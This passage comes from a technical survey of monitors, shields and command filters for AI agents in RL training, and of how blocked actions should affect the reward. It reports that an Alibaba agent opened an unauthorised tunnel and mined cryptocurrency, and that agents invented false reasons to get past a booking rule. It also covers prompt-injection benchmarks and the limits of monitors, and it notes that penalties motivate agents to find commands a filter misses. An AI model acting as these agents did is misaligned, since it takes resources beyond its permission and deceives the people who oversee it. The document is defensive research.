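Recording the rule's purpose with each refusal lets a developer count blocked actions separately for each purpose. If the count combines attempts to open a text editor with attempts to reach a forbidden server, a falling total may only mean that the agent has learned to avoid the editor.

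### Fixed rules and learned guards

A fixed rule takes almost no compute to run and always gives the same result for the same command, but it can't account for commands its author didn't anticipate. A learned guard is a language model that classifies a proposed action as safe or unsafe based on its context. Products already combine the two. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, runs a fixed set of read-only commands without asking, and in its automatic mode a classifier handles most of the permission requests that would otherwise go to the user.

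In *ToolSafe*, Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026) trained a guard called TS-Guard from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Before each tool call, the guard reads the user's request, the history and the proposed call. It writes a short analysis, then judges whether the request is harmful, whether the call is linked to an attack, and whether the call is safe, controversial or unsafe. The researchers trained it with GRPO on about 2,200 labelled calls, with a reward of one third for each correct judgement.

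The test used 7,188 calls from three collections. In AgentHarm, users make harmful requests. In ASB and AgentDojo, attackers plant instructions in text that the agent reads, which is called prompt injection. The false-alarm rates below are calculated from the published accuracy and detection figures, with controversial calls counted as unsafe.

| Test set | Unsafe calls detected | Safe calls wrongly flagged |
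|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | 97% | 46% |
| ASB | 94% | 4% |
| AgentDojo | 89% | 7% |

The results depend on where the developer sets the threshold. If the guard blocks only the calls it rates unsafe and allows those it rates controversial, the false-alarm rate on AgentDojo falls below 1%, but the detection rate falls to 53%. Training the guard also helped. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model given the same instructions, detected every unsafe call on AgentDojo but also flagged 62% of the safe ones.

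*ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) is closer to a formal shield. GPT-4o turns policy documents into logical rules made of yes-or-no facts, such as whether the user has given consent. The system groups the rules by the kind of action they concern. When an agent proposes an action, the system retrieves the relevant rules, uses tools to establish the facts, and checks each rule with code. It then combines the results using learned weights, because treating every rule as absolute can cause many false alarms. Because language models write the rules and help establish the facts, there is no proof that the system is safe.

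The test set contains 3,110 recorded sequences of actions from six web environments, including a shop and the code-hosting service GitLab. ShieldAgent was right in 90.4% of cases where the attacker had tampered with the agent's memory and in 91.7% where the attacker had altered a web page. Its false-alarm rates were 5.6% and 4.0%. A simpler method, in which GPT-4o checked each rule in turn and any apparent violation raised an alarm, was right in about 82% of cases. Its false-alarm rates were higher, at 18.1% and 15.0%, because every extra rule is another chance for a mistake.

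Chen and colleagues also let ShieldAgent advise a web agent as it worked. The share of the agent's completed GitLab tasks that complied with the policies rose from 22.8% to 50.7%.

Speed may determine which checker is practical in training. TS-Guard takes 1.36 seconds per check, or about 19 hours of checking for the roughly 50,000 commands in a large NVIDIA training step. To finish within the step's twenty minutes, the developer would need to run nearly 60 checks at once. ShieldAgent takes 31 to 34 seconds and about ten GPT-4o queries per test sample. In their own comparison, Mou and colleagues estimated its time at about 10 seconds because they had no access to its code.

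False alarms also add up. A guard that wrongly refuses 4% of harmless commands would refuse about four in a rollout with 100 of them, so what happens after a refusal matters a great deal. Mou and colleagues compared ending the task with returning the guard's analysis to the agent, using GPT-4o as the agent on AgentDojo. Without a guard, the attack succeeded in 56% of cases and the agent completed 27% of the users' tasks. Both responses cut successful attacks to about 1%, but ending the task lowered completion to 21%, while returning the analysis raised it to 43%.

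All of these results come from language models, but none of the protected agents was learning during the tests. The tests also involve attackers and harmful requests, whereas a coding agent in training is usually given a genuine bug report, and the danger comes from its own attempts to fix the bug. Two of TS-Guard's three judgements would therefore have little to detect. A developer can't use its figures to predict how often it would catch a careless `pkill` or flag an ordinary build command. To find out, the developer would have to label a sample of commands from the training environment.

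Fixed rules can sensibly decide most commands, with the guard checking only those that the rules can't classify and that could affect something outside the sandbox. If one command in a hundred went to the guard, the checks for a 50,000-command step would take about eleven minutes even if they ran one after another.

### A rule table for one environment

Suppose a developer trains an agent to repair the calendar library from the first section. The agent runs in containers that share processes and memory with the training program, as in NVIDIA's setup. The errors in the table are predictions based on the information available to each layer, not measurements.

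| Rule and layer | Purpose | What it misses | What it blocks wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permit writing only to the project folder and `/tmp` (operating system) | Protect the machine and its data | Damage inside the project folder | Build tools that keep a cache elsewhere |
| Permit connections only to a package library (network) | Protect outside services, and stop the agent from downloading the repair | A newer release of the calendar library that already contains the repair | Tests that call an outside service |
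| Put no passwords or keys in the sandbox (credentials) | Protect outside accounts | A key that someone left in the project's files | Tasks that need a login |
| Kill processes above a memory limit (watchdog) | Keep the training run alive | Many small processes, if the limit applies to each one separately | Large but legitimate test runs |
| Refuse `killall` and `pkill` (command text) | Keep the training run alive | The same command inside a script, or `kill` with a process number | Stopping the agent's own hung server |
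| Refuse editors and bare Python prompts (parsed command) | Avoid wasted time | A program that asks a question halfway through | Useful interactive sessions |
| Undo edits that introduce syntax errors (editing tool) | Help the agent succeed | Wrong code with correct syntax | Changes that need two steps |
| Leave test-configuration files out of the patch (scoring) | Keep the reward honest | Code that recognises the tests and returns the expected answers | Repairs that really need a new test setting |

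If the developer moves to Docker, they can drop the rule against `killall` and `pkill` and replace the watchdog with Docker's memory limits. The network rule needs the most care. For this task, the developer should either remove newer releases of the calendar library from the package library or install everything in advance and close the network connection.

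## Hazards that depend on the state or on the sequence of actions

Most rules in the table above depend only on the command itself. For example, the filter blocks every `pkill` and allows every connection to the package library. Such rules can't prevent every kind of harm, because the same command can be harmless at one moment and destructive at another.

Suppose an agent runs `rm -r cache/*` to clear old build files. In most sandboxes, `cache` is an ordinary folder in a scratch copy of the project, and the command only frees disk space. In a few, an engineer has replaced the folder with a link to storage that all the training tasks share, so that agents don't keep downloading the same packages. The shell follows that link, and the command deletes the packages for every task.

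Another agent works for a customer-service team. It has permission to export customer records to a file, which it does to prepare monthly summaries, and to post to a public channel, which it does to announce outages. But if it exports the records and then posts them, it publishes customers' private data using only permitted calls.

### Why a rule without memory must err

Suppose a filter reads only the command *a* and lets it run with probability *q*. In state *s*₁ the command is safe, and in state *s*₂ it does harm. The filter can't tell the two states apart, so it uses the same *q* in both:

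$$\Pr(\text{needless refusal in } s_1) + \Pr(\text{harm in } s_2) = (1-q) + q = 1$$

A fixed rule has *q* equal to 0 or 1, so it either blocks the safe use or allows the harmful one. Choosing at random reduces one error only by increasing the other.

Suppose one sandbox in 200 has the linked folder, and agents run the clean-up command once in each of 10,000 rollouts. If a rule allows the command, agents will wipe the shared storage about 50 times, but blocking it would refuse about 9,950 harmless commands.

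The argument applies to any filter, however sophisticated, that lacks the fact separating a safe situation from a dangerous one. A learned guard that reads only the command has the same limit as a text pattern. So does a filter that reads part of the state, whenever that part is the same in both situations.

For the clean-up command, that fact is where the link leads, and a filter can look it up just before the command runs. A write limit in the operating system has the same effect, because the system checks the real location of each file. For the customer records, checking the current files may not be enough. The agent could have deleted the exported file after reading it, and the records would still be in the agent's context, so the filter needs a log showing that the export happened.

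### A monitor with two states

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) works out what a filter with memory can enforce. Schneider's monitors check a program's steps one at a time and stop the program just before it breaks a rule. The memory is a security automaton, which consists of a set of states, one or more starting states, and a function that gives the next state for each step. If the function gives no next state for a step, the monitor blocks that step.

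Schneider's first example has two states and forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file. With different labels, the same automaton covers the customer records:

```
      +---------+    export records    +----------+
 ---> |  clean  | -------------------> | exported |
      +---------+                      +----------+
  any other call:                  post publicly: block
  run it, stay in "clean"          any other call: run it,
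                                   stay in "exported"
```

The agent can post freely until it exports records, and after that it can't post at all. Schneider's monitor would end the program when it attempted the forbidden post, but a command filter can return an error and let the agent continue, because exporting records without posting them is allowed.

This rule is stricter than the developer wants. After preparing a monthly summary, the agent can no longer announce an outage, even though the announcement would contain no customer data. The filter could instead mark the exported file and block only posts that attach it, but then it would miss posts in which the agent retypes the records.

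### Why no monitor enforces the exact rule

The developer's actual goal is to prevent any information in the records from reaching the public channel. Schneider shows that no monitor of this type can enforce exactly that goal.

Suppose the agent exports the records and then posts "Maintenance tonight at ten". The post reveals something about a figure in the records if the agent's choice of hour depended on that figure, but reveals nothing about the records if the agent would have posted the same words whatever they contained. The calls are identical in both cases. Telling the cases apart would require information about what the agent would have posted with different records, which the monitor can't get from a single run.

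In Schneider's terms, a security policy *P* is a condition on the set Π of all the runs that a program can produce. A monitor judges each run separately, so it can enforce only policies of the form

$$P(\Pi) \iff \hat{P}(\sigma) \text{ holds for every run } \sigma \in \Pi$$

where *P̂* is a test that a single run passes or fails. A monitor also can't know the future. If it rejects the beginning of a run, it must reject every continuation, including those that would have put things right. And it has to reject a bad run after finitely many steps. Together these conditions describe the safety properties that formal shields also require. Policies about information flow fall outside them because they compare runs with one another.

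A developer can still enforce a stricter policy that implies the one they want, as the two-state automaton does for posts made through the posting tool. Schneider illustrates the drawback with the extreme case of a policy that satisfies any safety requirement by forbidding every run.

A monitor may be unable to enforce even a safety property if it doesn't control the events that would violate it. Schneider's example is the rule that nobody may be denied a resource for more than a fixed number of seconds. The monitor can stop the program, but time keeps passing and the limit can still be exceeded. Similarly, in the earlier backup example, a filter on the agent's commands can't stop the purge service from carrying out a purge that is already pending.

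Schneider also warns that a system may offer many ways to send a message, some obscure, and that the automaton works only if its definition of sending includes them all. In the customer-service example, "post publicly" must cover every tool that can publish text. The agent must also be unable to change the monitor's memory, so the developer should store that memory outside the sandbox. Many rollouts run at once during training, and if one saves exported records to a shared service and another posts them, a monitor with separate memory for each rollout will not link the two actions.

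### The price of memory

The export rule depends on one yes-or-no fact, so tracking it requires two states. Each additional independent fact doubles the number of states, so 20 facts require 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 states.

Storing the current state still takes only 20 bits, one for each fact. Schneider avoids listing states by writing the automaton as a few variables and rules for updating them. He also shows that several monitors running side by side enforce all their policies together, so a developer can write 20 small automata instead of one with a million states.

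The number of combinations of facts matters when a program has to look ahead. To compute a formal shield, the program must work out where each action could lead from every combination. With ten kinds of call, 20 yes-or-no facts already require about ten million entries. A filter that keeps 20 such facts about each of 1,000 customers needs only 20,000 bits of storage, but no computer could enumerate the combinations.

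Keeping the recorded facts accurate may take more work than storing them, because someone has to identify every command that could change each fact. If a filter records that a backup exists and then misses the command that deletes the backup, it may permit a later deletion that a filter without memory would have blocked.

### Monitors that hold back or add actions

A command filter can do more than stop a program. *Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) compares four kinds of monitor. A truncation automaton can only halt the program. A suppression automaton can also drop single actions, much like a filter that returns an error instead of running a command. An insertion automaton can add actions, and an edit automaton can both drop and add them. In the paper, a good monitor must always produce output that obeys the policy, and it must preserve the meaning of any run that already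 obeys the policy.

A monitor that can insert actions can sometimes make a command safe instead of refusing it. When an agent tries to delete a folder without a backup, the monitor could make the backup itself and then let the deletion run. Ligatti and colleagues illustrate insertion with a San Francisco cable car, whose passengers must show a ticket either before or after they board. The monitor can insert the ticket-showing step as soon as someone boards. It does no harm if the passenger shows the ticket again later, and a second backup is usually harmless too.

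An edit automaton can also hold actions back. Suppose every change to a customer's account must have an entry in an audit log. This requirement is not a safety property, because the agent can always add a missing entry later. The monitor can hold a change back while reporting to the agent that it succeeded, then carry out the change and the log entry together when the entry arrives. If the agent never writes the entry, the account never changes. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker prove in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* that edit automata can therefore enforce more than safety properties, even for programs that never end. They compare the method to a database transaction, which takes effect as a whole or not at all.

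But the monitor can only hold back an action if it can imitate the result. For example, Ligatti and colleagues note that it can't wait for the reply to an email before deciding whether to send the email. Their 2003 report gives a stricter limit for programs that need the result of each action before they continue. If such a program may attempt actions in any order, even a monitor that can drop and add actions can enforce only safety properties.

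Tool-using agents usually work this way, because they read the output of one call before they write the next. This agrees with Ray's result about payments that need a later confirmation. Inside a training sandbox, the developer can more easily let the agent work on a disposable copy that returns real outputs, and have the trainer decide afterwards which changes to keep. Amazon's trainer similarly extracts only the patch from a finished rollout.

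### From a written manual to a shield

Someone has to write the automaton for each of these monitors. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) automates most of this work for agents that follow a company manual. In its running example, which uses a business-travel manual, an employee asks an agent to book a business-class flight from Toronto to Chicago and gives no urgent reason. Without a shield, agents given such tasks often invent an urgent reason or never book anything.

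The program first translates the rules about order into linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events. In the formulas below, *x* and *y* are the two cities.

| Rule | Formula |
|---|---|
| Check the distance before any booking | ¬(train(*x*, *y*) ∨ flight(*x*, *y*)) **W** checked(*x*, *y*) |
| Never fly less than 500 km | **G**(short(*x*, *y*) → **G** ¬flight(*x*, *y*)) |
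| Make a successful booking before finishing | **F**(train_ok(*x*, *y*) ∨ flight_ok(*x*, *y*)) |

The symbols ¬, ∨ and → stand for "not", "or" and "implies". **G** means "always, from now on" and **F** means "at some point before the end". A formula *p* **W** *q* requires *p* to hold until *q* happens, or throughout if *q* never happens. The shield tracks each pair of cities separately, so checking the distance from Toronto to Chicago doesn't allow the agent to book a trip to Montreal.

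The booking requirement obliges the agent to act, which a monitor can't normally force it to do. MENTOR therefore treats "finish the task" as a tool call and blocks it while a booking is outstanding. This turns "eventually book" into "never finish before booking", which a filter can enforce. The agent may still run out of calls without booking anything, and in some tests the shield stops blocking the finish call after 25 calls.

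Rules about arguments need a different notation, because an argument may be any text or number. One rule in the manual permits business class only if the traveller has an urgent reason and no economy seat is available:

$$\text{class} = \text{business} \;\rightarrow\; \text{business\_allowed}(h,x,y)$$

Here *h* is the history so far. When an argument breaks a rule, a program called a solver searches for values that the rules permit. In this case it finds economy class.

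Three language-model agents produce the formulas. One translates the manual into formulas, and another invents sequences of calls and labels each as compliant or not. An ordinary program then checks whether the formulas classify the sequences as the labels do. If the results differ from the labels, the agents revise the formulas or the labels, and a third agent settles remaining disputes. Anand and colleagues note that agreement is evidence, but not proof, that the formulas match the manual.

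Another program turns the order rules into a game between the agent and its environment, like the one for the hot-water tank. Each position in the game records which requirements remain. The program then computes a strategy template, which marks the calls at each position that would make a violation unavoidable and the calls that would bring the agent closer to meeting its obligations. Because the template marks both kinds, the shield can suggest calls to the agent as well as block them.

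In the travel example, the agent first tries to book a train and then a flight. The shield blocks both and tells the agent to check the distance. The distance is 700 km, so flying is allowed. The agent then requests business class, but the shield blocks this and proposes the same flight in economy. The agent accepts, and the confirmed booking lets it finish. Each refusal includes the relevant passage of the manual and a specific call to make. If a developer controls how the model generates text, MENTOR can also alter the probabilities of the words in a tool call.

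The checks are deterministic, but another language model, the labeler, converts the employee's request and any free-text tool output into facts. For example, it decides whether an answer about the distance means above or below 500 km.

### How well the shield worked

Anand and colleagues tested MENTOR on eight sets of benchmark tasks, four from MANTRA, two from AgentOrca and two from SOP-Bench. The table gives the percentage of single runs on MANTRA that both completed the task and followed the manual. Each percentage is an average, calculated from the published figures, over four downloadable models (Llama 3.1, Qwen3, Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4).

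| Tasks | No guard | AgentSpec | Progent | DynaGuard | MENTOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations, such as installing software | 56 | 65 | 58 | 36 | 76 |
| Sneaky Sasquatch, such as treating a patient | 51 | 48 | 48 | 48 | 72 |
| Retail | 31 | 39 | 34 | 26 | 48 |
| Airline | 45 | 51 | 46 | 36 | 65 |

AgentSpec checks fixed rules, which MENTOR's translation program wrote for this comparison. Progent uses a language model to write and revise the rules during the task. DynaGuard is a language model that judges each call. MENTOR did best on average in all four sets, although AgentSpec scored slightly higher with Qwen3.6 on operations and retail. The shielded 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 outperformed unshielded GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 in every set.

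The shield also helped the proprietary models. By a stricter measure, which counts a task as solved only if all five attempts succeed, GPT-5.4 mini rose from 34% to 61% on the airline tasks and from 21% to 40% on the retail tasks. Haiku 4.5 rose only from 23% to 26% on retail.

The gains on AgentOrca were larger for weak models. By the same five-attempt measure, adding a shield raised Llama 3.1 from 0% to 76% on the banking tasks and from 0% to 85% on the healthcare tasks. It raised Qwen3.6 from 82% to 90% on banking and from 87% to 92% on healthcare.

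The researchers left SOP-Bench out of their main results because its scorer was faulty. In one set of tasks, an agent had to look up a patient's details, such as insurance status, and then enter them to register the patient. The registration tool ignored what the agent entered and returned the correct answer from a database, and the scorer checked only that answer. In 68% of the runs that the scorer counted as successes for unshielded Qwen3, the agent had entered details that didn't match its lookups. With MENTOR's text advice, no successful run had this fault. A developer who used such a scorer as the reward in training would reinforce false entries.

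MENTOR's results depend heavily on the labeler, which supplies facts about the state, because reliable logic can't compensate for wrong facts. On the Sneaky Sasquatch tasks, the shielded Qwen3 succeeded three times out of three on 80% of tasks when GPT-4.1 was the labeler, but on only 2% when Llama 3.1 was. With a 4-billion-parameter model that the researchers trained as a labeler, it reached 68%.

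### When a refusal gives no way forward

Failures in the other guards can leave an agent stuck. In one airline task, DynaGuard blocked all 50 of Gemma 4's calls, including simple lookups. Its explanation, that the manual required the user's confirmation before any action, was wrong. Gemma 4 repeated the same three calls until it reached its limit. DynaGuard's record contained only calls that had run, not its earlier refusals, so it kept giving the same explanation.

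A correct refusal can also leave the agent stuck. On the business-class task, AgentSpec blocked the forbidden booking in 13 of 20 runs but didn't suggest economy class, and five runs ended without a flight. When no guard intervened, the booking tool rejected the request with an error message that business class required an urgent reason, and agents often made one up. An error message that names an exception can therefore prompt a false claim, whereas MENTOR's message suggests a call that is faithful to the request.

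These examples make a good case for giving agents advice, but Anand and colleagues didn't test MENTOR with the same rules and the advice removed. The guards also differ in their memory and in how they interpret text, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from advice alone. An experiment by Mou and colleagues also supports giving advice. Agents in it completed twice as many tasks when they received a guard's analysis as when the guard ended the task.

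Telling the agent which step it missed doesn't always work. In one task, a Llama 3.1 agent had to check an inventory before giving a patient food. MENTOR blocked the call to give food and named the missing check, but the agent tried other calls, repeated the blocked one and never treated the patient.

MENTOR shields agents at run time and trains only a labeler. The agents' weights stayed fixed, so the results can't show whether an agent trained with the shield would learn the procedure or come to rely on the advice. The tasks also had written manuals and a limited set of tools, and an agent with a general shell has neither.

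Cost would not be a serious obstacle to using such a shield in training. Using GPT-4.1 as the labeler cost 0.3 to 1.2 cents per task. At that rate, a training step with 512 rollouts, like NVIDIA's, would cost roughly $1.50 to $6. Coding rollouts are much longer and would probably cost more.

### Unplanned network and computing activity at Alibaba

*Let It Flow*, which describes how Alibaba trained its ROME agent, provides evidence of such hazards in actual training. Alibaba Cloud's firewall raised alarms about the training servers after detecting attempts to reach resources on the internal network, along with traffic typical of cryptocurrency mining.

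The team first suspected a misconfigured network or an outside attacker. When the alarms kept returning at irregular times in several training runs, the engineers compared the firewall's timestamps with the training logs. They found that the suspicious traffic coincided with rollouts in which the agent was calling tools and running code, and that the agent had started the activity itself.

In one case, the agent opened a remote-access tunnel from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside address. The team also found that the agent had used graphics processors to mine cryptocurrency, which took computing power away from training. Nobody had prompted the agent to do either, and its tasks didn't require it.

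*Let It Flow* attributes this behaviour to reinforcement learning, which it suggests can produce such actions as side effects of tool use. This is plausible but not established, and the paper doesn't report how often the incidents occurred or whether the model behaved this way before reinforcement learning. In response, the team built tasks with hidden hazards, such as a code-editing task that nudges the agent towards changing protected system files. The team paired these tasks with examples of safe behaviour for later training.

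A filter with no memory of earlier actions could have stopped the tunnel by checking network addresses against an allowlist, provided that the outside address wasn't on the list. The misuse of processors is harder to detect because some coding tasks legitimately run long computations. A filter would need information about what the task requires and would have to track the total computing time that each rollout has used, including time used by background programs that continue after a tool call returns.

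## How a blocked action should count in the reward

If a network allowlist had stopped the Alibaba agent from opening its tunnel, the agent would have read an error message and might still have finished its coding task. If it had, the trainer would have had to give one score to a rollout that contained both a good code repair and an attempt to open a tunnel.

A developer can handle a blocked action in five main ways. The filter can return an error and let the agent continue, so that the reward depends only on the tests. The trainer can also subtract a penalty from that reward. The filter can run a safe command in place of the forbidden one. The trainer can end the rollout at the block, or exclude the rollout from the training data.

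### Two ways to score a corrected action

Alshiekh and colleagues asked how to reward a blocked action when a post-shield replaces unsafe actions. The learner uses the observed reward for the action that was carried out. The action it originally proposed is harder to score, because it was never carried out.

One option is to give a blocked action a negative reward, so the agent learns that the action is unsafe in that state without ever causing the harm. The other is to give it the reward earned by the safe action that replaces it. The unsafe proposal and its replacement then earn the same reward, so even an optimal policy may propose many unsafe actions.

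The shield has to stay on after training even if blocked actions were punished, because the learned policy may still contain unsafe actions.

Their experiments don't clearly favour penalising blocked actions either. In one grid world, a robot had to visit two regions without hitting a second robot that circled the centre. Some versions of the learner could submit a ranked list of three actions, and the shield ran the first safe one. Only a shielded learner with the ranked list and no penalty found the best path. Learners that were penalised, or that proposed only one action at each step, learned a worse one.

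Those learners kept a separate value for every action in every state, so they could adjust the value of one bad proposal without changing the others. GRPO normally gives the whole rollout one number, so a block is harder to score.

### Eight rollouts, two of them with a block

Suppose an agent attempts the calendar repair eight times and gets a reward of 1 if it passes the tests and 0 if it fails. In six rollouts it never triggers the filter, and three of these pass. In the other two it proposes a forbidden command, such as `pkill python`, reads the error and continues. One of these two passes.

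If the block doesn't affect the reward, half of the rollouts earn 1, so the mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5. The forbidden command gets an advantage of +1 in the rollout that succeeded and −1 in the one that failed. These roughly cancel, so training leaves the command about as likely as before.

Now suppose the trainer subtracts a penalty *p* from each rollout that contains a block. The mean falls to 0.5 − 0.25*p*, and the blocked rollout that succeeded has the advantage

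$$A = \frac{(1-p)-(0.5-0.25p)}{\sigma} = \frac{0.5-0.75p}{\sigma}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the eight rewards. A penalty of 0.5 looks severe, since it takes away half the value of a repair. But the rollout still gets about +0.23, so training still makes its forbidden command more likely. (The blocked rollout that failed gets −1.61, so the command loses ground overall.) Only a penalty above two thirds makes the advantage of the blocked success negative.

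That threshold depends on the task. If a share *s* of the rollouts succeed and a share *b* contain a block, the penalty has to exceed

$$\frac{1-s}{1-b}$$

If all eight rollouts on an easy task succeed and one contains a block, any penalty pushes that rollout's reward below the group average. If the only success on a hard task is also the only rollout with a block, the penalty has to exceed 1 to do this, and a blocked success then scores worse than a failure without a block. If all eight rollouts contain a block, the penalty lowers every reward equally and has no effect.

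The table compares the five responses on the same eight rollouts, assuming that both blocked rollouts pass the tests when given a safe substitute and that a rollout ending at the block earns 0.

| Response | Action stored for training | Reward | Credit for the forbidden command | What the agent tends to learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return an error and continue | The proposed command | Test result | +1 and −1 | The command makes little difference |
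| Subtract a penalty of 0.5 | The proposed command | Test result minus 0.5 | +0.23 and −1.61 | The command is costly, though a success can still excuse it |
| Run a safe substitute | The proposed command | Test result after the substitute | +0.77 and +0.77 | The command works |
| End the rollout | The proposed command, as the last action | 0 | −0.77 and −0.77 | The command is as bad as any failure |
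| Drop the rollout | None | None | None | Nothing about the command |

### Errors without a penalty

Language models trained on results alone keep making errors that don't lower their reward. In *rStar2-Agent* (2025), models called tools while working towards an answer, and the reward depended only on whether the final answer was right. The share of faulty tool calls in correctly answered rollouts fell at first and then levelled off at about 15% for Qwen2.5-32B and 10% for Qwen3-14B. These were ordinary mistakes rather than safety blocks, but an unpenalized block is much the same for training purposes, since the agent reads an error, tries something else and may still earn the full reward.

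A developer can't rely on failed rollouts to train out a forbidden command. *Gradient Coupling* (2025) points out that flawed actions also appear in failures, often more frequently than in successes, so their total credit should be negative. But the agents trained with GRPO in the paper kept repeating actions, and some of the repetition became more consistent.

The content of the error message also affects the agent's behavior. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) tested a filter that checks each call against a policy written in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. In tests on five Qwen models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, at least 33 forbidden calls ran without the filter and none ran with it. When the filter returned the violated rule and a hint instead of a bare denial, the agents repeated blocked calls less often, and four of the five models completed more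 tasks. The filter in *OSGuard* (2026) also returns its reason, then lets the agent revise its proposal from the same state up to a fixed number of times.

Neither project used its filter while training agents. In training, if a hint in the block message rescued the blocked rollout that would otherwise have failed, the forbidden command's credit in that rollout would change from −1 to +0.77. The better the agent recovers from blocks, the more a reward with no penalty for blocks reinforces the commands that trigger them. This is a reason to score the blocked command separately while still giving the hint.

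### What a penalty does to the rest of the rollout

Penalizing the whole rollout also penalizes the good work in it. With a penalty of 0.8, the blocked success in the example gets an advantage of −0.16. Training then makes the `pkill` command less likely, as intended, but also makes the correct repair less likely.

*When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) analyses the same problem for ordinary failures. When an agent runs several calls correctly and then makes a reasoning error, all those calls receive the same negative advantage. Under the assumptions of the paper's proof, the total credit on tool calls is negative exactly when failed rollouts contain more tool text per turn than successful ones. This can happen even if most rollouts succeed. Penalties for blocks would probably also lower the credit on tool calls, because an agent that makes more calls has more chances to trigger the filter.

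*Gradient Coupling* describes a wider move towards scoring individual steps, which would suit blocked actions well. Because the filter identifies the call it blocked, the trainer could leave +1 on the repair and put −1 on the tokens of the forbidden command. The trainer would also have to decide whether to penalize the reasoning just before the call. If the agent wrote "I'll kill every Python process" and then tried to do it, penalizing only the command would leave the plan with full credit.

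*Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO* (2026) uses another method for tool calls that fail with an error. A simulator writes a diagnosis of the error, and the trainer samples several new continuations from that point. Since they all start with the same mistake, any difference in reward comes from how well the agent recovered. A trainer could treat a blocked command the same way, teaching the agent to recover without rewarding it for issuing the command.

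GRPO can also cancel out the size of a penalty when it divides advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose all eight rollouts in a group pass the tests, but one is penalized for a blocked action. After the division, that rollout's advantage is −√7, or about −2.65, whether the penalty is 0.01 or 0.9. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), on the training of Cursor's coding model, gives this kind of distortion as its reason for leaving the division out. Without it, the advantage scales with the penalty and is about −0.01 for the smaller one and −0.79 for the larger.

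False alarms are also a danger, because a guard that wrongly refuses 4% of harmless commands refuses about four in a rollout of 100. At 0.5 points each, those refusals subtract 2 points, twice what the agent earns for the repair. The easiest way to score better would be to run fewer commands, including fewer tests. If the trainer applies at most one penalty per rollout, about 98% of these rollouts receive it (assuming that the errors are independent), so it nearly cancels out when rollouts are compared.

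*Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) uses a judge to compare whole rollouts of the same task, instead of applying a fixed penalty for each violation. The judge awards each rollout between 0 and 3 points for safety and appropriateness, and can prefer an early refusal to a late abort, or safe tool use to progress made by unsafe means. A separate score of up to 2 points covers the format of the agent's output, so a misplaced tag isn't treated like a dangerous call. The drawback is that the reward depends on the judge's opinion instead of the filter's record.

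A penalty of any kind also gives the agent a reason to look for commands that the filter misses.

### Evidence from drones and pendulums

The most careful comparisons of these options come from control tasks, not language models. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2023) compares three kinds of formal shield. Replacement swaps an unsafe action for a safe one, which was picked at random in the main tests. Projection swaps the unsafe action for the nearest safe one. Masking lets the learner choose only among safe actions, so no action needs correcting.

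The learners had to balance a pendulum or hold a simulated drone steady in a vertical plane while random disturbances pushed it. The researchers trained each combination with five learning algorithms and ten random starts. All three shields kept the learners safe throughout. On the drone task, where the methods differed more clearly, replacement earned the highest reward on average and needed the fewest interventions.

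For replacement and projection, they also varied what the learner stored after a correction:

- the proposed action, with the reward that followed the safe one;
- the same, minus a penalty;
- the safe action, with its reward;
- the penalized proposal and the safe action, as two separate records.

Storing the proposed action with a penalty gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions under both shields, and a constant penalty was enough. The reward was even higher than the average for learners trained without a shield.

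Storing the safe action helped with projection but hurt with replacement, most clearly with PPO, the algorithm GRPO is based on. PPO assumes that the current policy chose the actions it learns from, but a randomly picked replacement is often one the policy would hardly ever choose.

Krasowski and colleagues recommend a penalty where possible, but they warn that other tasks may need more careful tuning and that a learner might exploit the penalized reward in unintended ways. Their result also conflicts with the grid world of Alshiekh and colleagues, where penalties led to worse paths. Since the evidence on each side comes from so few tasks, the safest reading is that a penalty's effect depends on the task.

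### Different proposals, same result

A weakness of projection is that different unsafe actions can have the same outcome. If a drone's highest safe thrust is 10, proposals of 11 and 20 both become 10, lead to the same next state and earn the same reward. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2026) call this action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, and prove that all unsafe actions that project to the same safe action have the same value.

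This matters for algorithms with a critic, a second model that estimates how good each action is. The learner shifts towards actions that the critic rates higher. Aliased actions all get the same rating, so the learner gets no signal that 11 is closer to safety than 20. In one illustration, the policy settled on an unsafe action whose corrected version was not the best safe action.

A command filter can cause a more extreme form of aliasing. If every refusal returns the same error, an agent that tries `pkill python` and one that tries to upload a password face the same consequence. GRPO has no critic, but the problem remains because it compares total rewards, and two rollouts that differ only in the blocked command get the same total.

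The usual remedy in control is a penalty that grows with the size of the correction:

$$r' = r - \alpha\,\lVert u_{\text{proposed}} - u_{\text{executed}} \rVert^2$$

Here *r* is the ordinary reward, the two *u*'s are the proposed and executed actions, and α sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty for proposing 20 is now 100 times the penalty for proposing 11, which gives the learner a gradient to follow.

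Markgraf and colleagues tested such penalties on a pendulum, a drone, a building's energy system, and a navigation task. With an algorithm that samples actions from a policy, as a language model does, the penalties helped significantly on the pendulum and the drone and slightly on the energy task. They slightly hurt performance in navigation, where the shortest route runs close to the obstacles. These results use the best of four penalty weights, and too high a weight could seriously hurt performance on the pendulum. Navigation may be the closest parallel to a coding agent, whose useful commands often resemble dangerous ones. A heavy penalty for deleting the wrong folder could discourage the agent from cleaning up at all.

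Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, used the same formula to train a simulated drone to fly a figure of eight with PPO. They stored the proposed action, because PPO needs data from its own policy, and started each attempt from a state that the filter could keep safe. They tried weights of 0.1, 1, 10 and 100, and the drone scored highest with a weight of 1. It then scored up to 7.3% higher than after training with neither a filter nor a penalty, and 2.0% higher than after the best unfiltered training that penalized actual violations. All scores are from flights with the filter on.

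The filter made a larger difference to safety during training. With the filter, the drone broke a limit in 0.22% of training steps, compared with 82.8% when it trained without a filter or a penalty. But every version broke the limits again when tested without the filter.

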